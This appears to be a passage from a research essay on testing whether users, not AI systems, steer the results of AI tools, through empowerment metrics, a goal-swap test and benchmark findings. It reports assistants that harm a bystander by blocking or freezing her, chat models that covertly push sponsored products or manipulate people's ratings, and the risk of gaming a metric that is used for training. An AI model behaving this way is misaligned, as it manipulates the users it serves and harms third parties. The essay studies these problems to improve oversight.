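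Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a simpler calculation for systems already in use. It uses the share of runs in which the result satisfied the person's goal and the share in which it would have done so by chance. Suppose the follower who wants success only on some days wants it half the time, wants failure the other half, and acts accordingly. Her goal is satisfied in 90% of runs, compared with 50% by chance, so the formula gives 0.531 bits. This is the minimum information the results carry about her goals, and for the habitual follower that minimum is zero.

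Someone has to record what the person wanted on each run, and a high figure does not always mean that the person got it. If a technician secretly swapped the informed chooser's buttons, she would get the opposite of what she wanted every time, so an observer could still infer her goal perfectly from the results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the figure for monitoring but advise against training on it, because rewarding a system for the figure makes it an unreliable measure.

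### Increasing one person's control at another's expense

An assistant that increases its user's options may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid where boxes could block the way. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. Across four sets of 100 layouts, an assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of cases.

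In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because freeing her didn't help the user.

Assistants that inferred the user's goal harmed the bystander more often, in 49% to 96% of cases. The rate was highest when they could freeze the bystander for three steps, which kept her out of the user's way. Assistants trained on empowerment had their lowest rate, 27%, when they had the same ability. Leaving out the user's goals therefore has an advantage here, although the assistants trained on empowerment still harmed many bystanders.

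Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

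A plain sum still allows a large gain for one person to outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham instead combine individual powers I_h with a formula that favours the weakest:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h).

With ξ set to 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power, P, of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the total is still 4 bits, but P falls to 0.68. Raising the stronger person from 3 bits to 10 brings P up to only 0.997, and raising her further could not take it past 1 while the other person stays at 1 bit. An assistant that maximised P would then have to help the weaker person, even if the stronger one had paid for the assistant.

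## A specification for tools in which the user steers

A developer who trains an assistant to increase its user's control still needs a separate test of whether the user steers. The causal test involved changing how the world works and checking which party adapted. In a companion test, the developer can change what each party wants and check whose wishes the result follows.

### The goal-swap test

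Suppose both experiments at the approval desk now succeed every time but serve different goals. Experiment A leads to a quick publication, and B leads to a patent. Before each run, a coin toss decides which of the two the person should aim for, and a separate toss sets the AI's goal. Neither party learns the other's goal. The AI recommends the experiment that serves its own goal, the person presses a button, and a tester records which experiment runs. (Like the desk, the goal-swap test is an illustration made for this text, not a published method.)

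Each goal starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the tester calculates how much of it disappears when she learns which experiment ran. With the follower, the result always matches the AI's goal, so the tester learns the full bit about the AI's goal and nothing about the person's. With the random overrider, the result matches the AI's goal on 90% of runs, so the tester learns 0.531 bits about that goal and 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. She learns nothing about the overrider's own goal, because the overrider's dice rolls don't depend on it. The informed chooser knows which experiment serves which goal and presses the button that serves hers.

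| Person | Bits revealed about the person's goal | Bits revealed about the AI's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0 | 1 |
| Random overrider | 0 | 0.531 |
| Informed chooser | 1 | 0 |
| Coin tosser | 0 | 0 |

The two goals have to vary independently. If the person and the AI wanted the same thing on every run, as a good designer would hope, the follower and the informed chooser would both get 1 in each column. Baum and Laux make a related point about a supervisor who watches a system and deliberately leaves it alone. She does not change the output, but she would have stopped a bad one. Swapping the goals creates runs in which her readiness to intervene affects the output.

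The simple calculation can still miss influence. Suppose someone follows the AI when she wants a publication and does the opposite when she wants a patent. Over many runs the result matches each party's goal half the time, so both figures are zero, although the AI's recommendation affects every press. The tester can catch this by calculating the AI's figure separately for each of the person's goals and averaging them. The AI's figure in this example is then 1 bit, and the figures in the table stay the same.

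Chance also makes presses appear to reveal some information in short tests. Someone whose presses had nothing to do with her goal would appear to reveal about 0.04 bits on average over 20 runs, and about 0.004 bits over 200.

### Published tests that cover part of it

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues estimate how much can be inferred about a person's goals from results, which is close to the first column of the table. Several experiments cover the second column by varying the system's goal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the researchers secretly designated a random fifth of a shop's products as "sponsored". In one condition, they instructed a chat model to persuade people to choose those products. A person unaffected by the sponsorship would pick a sponsored product 20% of the time.

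*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises what appear to be the same experiments, by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants. Substantially more people chose sponsored e-books under active persuasion than when using a traditional search page that favoured those books. Salvi and colleagues did not deliberately vary the participants' own tastes, so the experiments provide half of a goal-swap test. The same review mentions work by Wadi and Ma, who varied which party a shopping agent acts for.

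Other studies record what people want before the system can influence them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated their options before and after talking to an AI agent. After talking to a manipulative agent, they rated the best option lower and the harmful ones higher than before, yet participants rated the manipulative agents themselves similarly to the others. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) also recorded users' inclinations before the assistant advised them, but the users were simulated.

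*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) compared four chatbots that served a user's goal to different degrees. Every user's goal was to correct factual errors, and one chatbot also simplified the text, which conflicted with that goal. The study measured how cooperative each chatbot seemed, but the manipulation experiment suggests that such impressions are a poor substitute for measuring the result.

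### Six clauses

A specification based on the goal-swap test could have six clauses:

1. The designer names the outcome and the variables: which feature of the result matters, which goals the user might have, what she can observe, and how the tester will vary the system's goal.
2. The user's goal moves the result. When only her goal changes, the result changes to suit it.
3. The system's goal does not move the result, whichever goal the user has.
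4. Random overrides earn no credit. Only a closer match between the result and the user's goal counts as steering.
5. The tester records the user's goal before she sees anything the system has produced.
6. The designer fixes the time scale over which the tester measures goals and results.

The designer also has to choose thresholds, since people make mistakes. An informed chooser who pressed the wrong button once in a hundred runs would reveal 0.92 bits about her goal, so a minimum of 0.9 bits would allow for that. Setting a maximum for the system's figure would not be enough by itself, because the coin tosser meets any such limit and an employer could lower the figure for the follower's AI by telling her to disobey at random.

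A request rarely states the whole goal, so naming the outcome takes some care. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes seven questions for recording a goal, including what outcome the user is pursuing, who is responsible for it, which broader objectives it serves and what steps the user is taking to reach it. A tester could use the answers to write down the goals before swapping them.

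Recording the user's goal first prevents a system from passing by changing what the user wants, as the slanted writing assistants did. But people also learn what they want by seeing drafts. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) distinguishes the target a user first describes, G₀, from the target she accepts after a long interaction, G_t. In its example, experts ask an AI for a chart and revise their request as they see each version. Different but equally reasonable series of proposals could lead them to different targets. Judging the system only by G₀ would penalize it when users discover what they want along the way, while judging it only by G_t would let it pass by manipulating them.

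A tester could record both and check whether G_t depends on the system's goal. If the experts end up wanting a simpler chart whichever kind the assistant favours, the drafts probably helped them discover a preference. If their preference varies to match the assistant's, its goal has changed theirs. The time scale matters because a user's goal may stay the same during one session but change over a month of sessions.

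### Three tools under the specification

In a branching text editor such as Loom, the named outcome might be whether an essay supports a new airport. The tester assigns the user one side and slants the model towards one side or the other. Suppose nine in ten continuations support the model's side, and one choice settles the essay's position. The user picks a continuation that supports her side if she sees one, and otherwise picks one that doesn't.

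With four continuations and a model slanted against her, she has a 34% chance of seeing one she wants. Averaged over all the swaps, the result carries 0.09 bits of information about her goal and 0.45 about the model's, although she makes every selection. With 20 continuations, her chance rises to 88% and the figures become 0.67 and 0.06. If she can write the sentence herself when none suits her, the figures are 1 and 0. The same editor can pass or fail depending on its settings and on how much effort its user makes. It could also pass when tested on the essay's position while a slant in some other respect went unnoticed, because the test covers only the outcome the designer named.

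Pantheon, which Dupuis built with the software engineer Sofia Vanhanen as part of the cyborgism project, reverses the usual roles of user and AI. *Pantheon Interface* (2024) explains that the user types her thoughts one at a time, and AI characters called daemons respond with questions and comments. A daemon receives the user's earlier thoughts on the current branch but none of the daemons' comments. The user can ignore a comment, click on it to see everything the model received, or return to an earlier thought and start a new branch.

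The user writes every thought in the record, but that isn't enough to satisfy the third clause. A tester would have to give the daemons a slant and see whether the user's conclusions shifted toward it. By default, the program picks the next daemon at random. Dupuis and Vanhanen tried a more intelligent selector but found it hard to make one that didn't strongly favor some daemons. Random selection removes that preference but not a slant that all the daemons share, and by default they all use the same chat model.

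Each default daemon also drafts many possible comments and keeps the most surprising one. One user found that some discarded questions were better than the one that appeared, and Dupuis had often noticed the same thing. He said that selecting for surprise was a crude way to stop daemons from repeating themselves. But this criterion is still built into the system, and it affects what the user thinks about next.

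Pantheon is supposed to make people think in ways they would not have on their own, so a ban on all influence would defeat its purpose. The designer could instead specify the user's conclusion as the outcome and require that it not depend on the daemons' slant, while letting the daemons affect which questions the user considers. This would suit someone deciding between two jobs, but it would be harder to apply to journaling, another suggested use, because the user may have no goal to record beforehand.

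Pantheon also has an "Ask AI" button, which turns the user's text into an instruction for a chat model. The specification has to cover each feature of this kind separately, because in these features the model follows the user's instructions.

An order-taking agent passes all six clauses, provided that the user did not get her goal from the agent. Suppose the user is told to aim for either a publication or a patent, and she orders the one she was assigned. If the agent obeys perfectly, the result gives 1 bit of information about her goal and none about the agent's.

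### Adding a requirement on individual choices

*Cyborgism* would still reject this agent, because it is a genie. The proposal calls for tools that give the user "fine-grained control" and a better understanding of the model. The goal-swap test identifies the source of the goal, but not of the choices made in pursuing it.

A designer could address this by applying the test to choices within a task. If the task is to write an angry letter to the coal industry, the tester lists four choices: which of two companies to accuse, which of two charges to make, whether to threaten a boycott, and whether to name the chief executive. She records the user's preference on each and varies the agent's preferences independently. There are 2⁴, or 16, possible letters.

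If the user orders only "an angry letter", the agent makes all four choices, and the letter reveals 4 bits about the agent's preferences and none about hers. If her order settles two of the choices, the letter reveals 2 bits about her preferences and 2 about the agent's. If the agent asks about each choice and obeys, the letter reveals 4 bits about her preferences and none about the agent's. The tester has to write the list of choices herself, because an agent that wrote it could keep control of a choice by leaving it out.

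*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) offers the closest published measure of who makes such choices. Its program, CoTrace, uses a language model to divide each goal in a conversation into checkable requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a day's itinerary. It then traces who introduced each requirement and what prompted it. In 638 real conversations, models accounted for only 11% to 26% of the shaping of goals, but they supplied a much larger share of the detailed requirements, including 47% in data analysis.

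CoTrace also detects indirect influence. In a small sample of requirements that users had introduced, 60% followed something the assistant had produced, such as a draft. This limits how much a tester can learn by recording preferences beforehand, since many users would not have thought of these requirements until they saw the assistant's work. CoTrace works from ordinary conversations, so it can't show what would have happened if either party had wanted something else. A tester could usefully combine the two methods, using CoTrace to find the choices and a goal-swap test to check who determines them.

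Kim and colleagues compared chat models with agents that act more independently and found that the agents introduced only 5% to 18% of requirements, while the chat models introduced 33% to 47%. They conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. But an agent may settle a detail by acting on it without stating it as a requirement, and a rule covering individual choices is most needed in such cases.

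The main drawback is that this takes more of the user's time. Anthropic estimates that people who use Claude Code make about 20% of the decisions about execution. If a job involved 100 such decisions and each took half a minute, requiring the user to make all of them would raise the user's share of the work from 10 minutes to 50. Frequent questions could also cause approval fatigue, which could leave the user steering less than before. Some choices, such as a missile's corrections for the wind, must be made too quickly to consult a person.

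A practical rule would therefore cover only choices where the user has a preference and enough time to express it. *Empower*, the programming assistant that stops where the next step is hard to predict, is an imperfect attempt to find these choices automatically. *Cyborgism* predicts some trade-off between usefulness and keeping agency with the human, and calls for one that is "obvious and navigable". Listing the choices the user gives up would at least make the trade-off more obvious.

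### Tracking and meaningful human control

The idea of testing control by changing what people want is older than *Cyborgism*. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to give a precise meaning to "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. A person's presence in the loop is not enough for such control, so the paper proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

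A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, it would have behaved differently. One of their examples is a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A photograph of a husky in the snow would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, a follower whose AI happens to share her goal seems to be steering until the two goals differ.

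The goal-swap test covers the part of tracking that concerns what people want, and the causal test covers the part that concerns facts. But tracking doesn't require the system to follow its user, because the relevant reasons may belong to designers, lawmakers or others. A self-driving car that refuses to break the speed limit can meet the tracking condition because it follows the reasons behind the traffic rules. The same car would fail the second clause if a goal-swap test varied whether the driver wanted to speed. Designers therefore have a good reason to limit the specification to outcomes that should be up to the user.

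An obedient order-taker can also meet the tracking condition, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow any number of devices between a person and the effects of her decision. The tracing condition adds that at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Someone who orders an agent to "generate money" with no idea that it might hack bank accounts does not meet this condition, though the agent's designer might. Tracing therefore rules out some order-takers but not all, because a person can understand an agent without making its choices.

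Tracking requires a moral judgement about whose reasons count and which ones are relevant, and by design the account leaves that judgement open for each setting. The goal-swap test avoids the judgement by assigning the goals, so it doesn't measure whether the user's goal is good. Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage may satisfy both conditions, and is responsible for the attack.

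### What HumanAgencyBench measures

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants behave in ways that support a user's agency. The paper defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting in one's environment. The benchmark has 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours. OpenAI's o3 language model scores each reply by deducting points for specified faults. The 25 models tested came out between February 2024 and August 2025, so the scores describe an earlier generation of assistants.

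| Behaviour | What a supportive reply does | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% | GPT-5 (Thinking), 81.4% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual value that the user states | 42.1% | Llama-4-Scout, 66.9% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's text | 39.6% | GPT-5 (Thinking), 85.3% |
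| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% | Gemini-2.5-Flash, 80.5% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% | Claude-4.1-Opus, 62.0% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% | Claude-3.5-Haiku, 93.5% |

The test of value manipulation is the closest to a goal swap. A simulated user cares deeply about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit, such as money. The assistant loses points if it pushes her towards the money. An unusual value is useful because the assistant is unlikely to have favoured it anyway.

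The test for deferring important decisions to the user detects a problem that the goal-swap test misses. The user asks the assistant to make a major decision for her, such as whether to quit her job, and says she will act on the answer. A perfectly obedient agent would score badly because it would make the decision. The typical reply in the study expressed some hesitation but still made a recommendation.

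A model can be good at leaving decisions to the user and bad at following her values, or the reverse. Anthropic's models had the highest average for deferring decisions, at 59.5%, and the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. xAI's models averaged 17.8% for deferring decisions and 52.0% for avoiding value manipulation. A single average would hide this difference. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn developers against treating the scores as targets or as an objective measure of agency.

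People also disagree about what good replies look like. When 468 people rated 900 replies, o3's agreement with their average score was moderate, at 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people agreed less with the average of the others, at 0.32. Some disagreement is reasonable, since an experienced user may prefer a quick answer based on a guess to a clarifying question.

The benchmark scores one reply at a time, so it can't show whether the user determines what happens next. An assistant could ask an excellent question, ignore the answer and still get full marks. A tester could extend each conversation by one turn and answer the assistant's question in two ways that reflect different goals. If the assistant's final advice was the same both times, the question gave the user no control over that advice.
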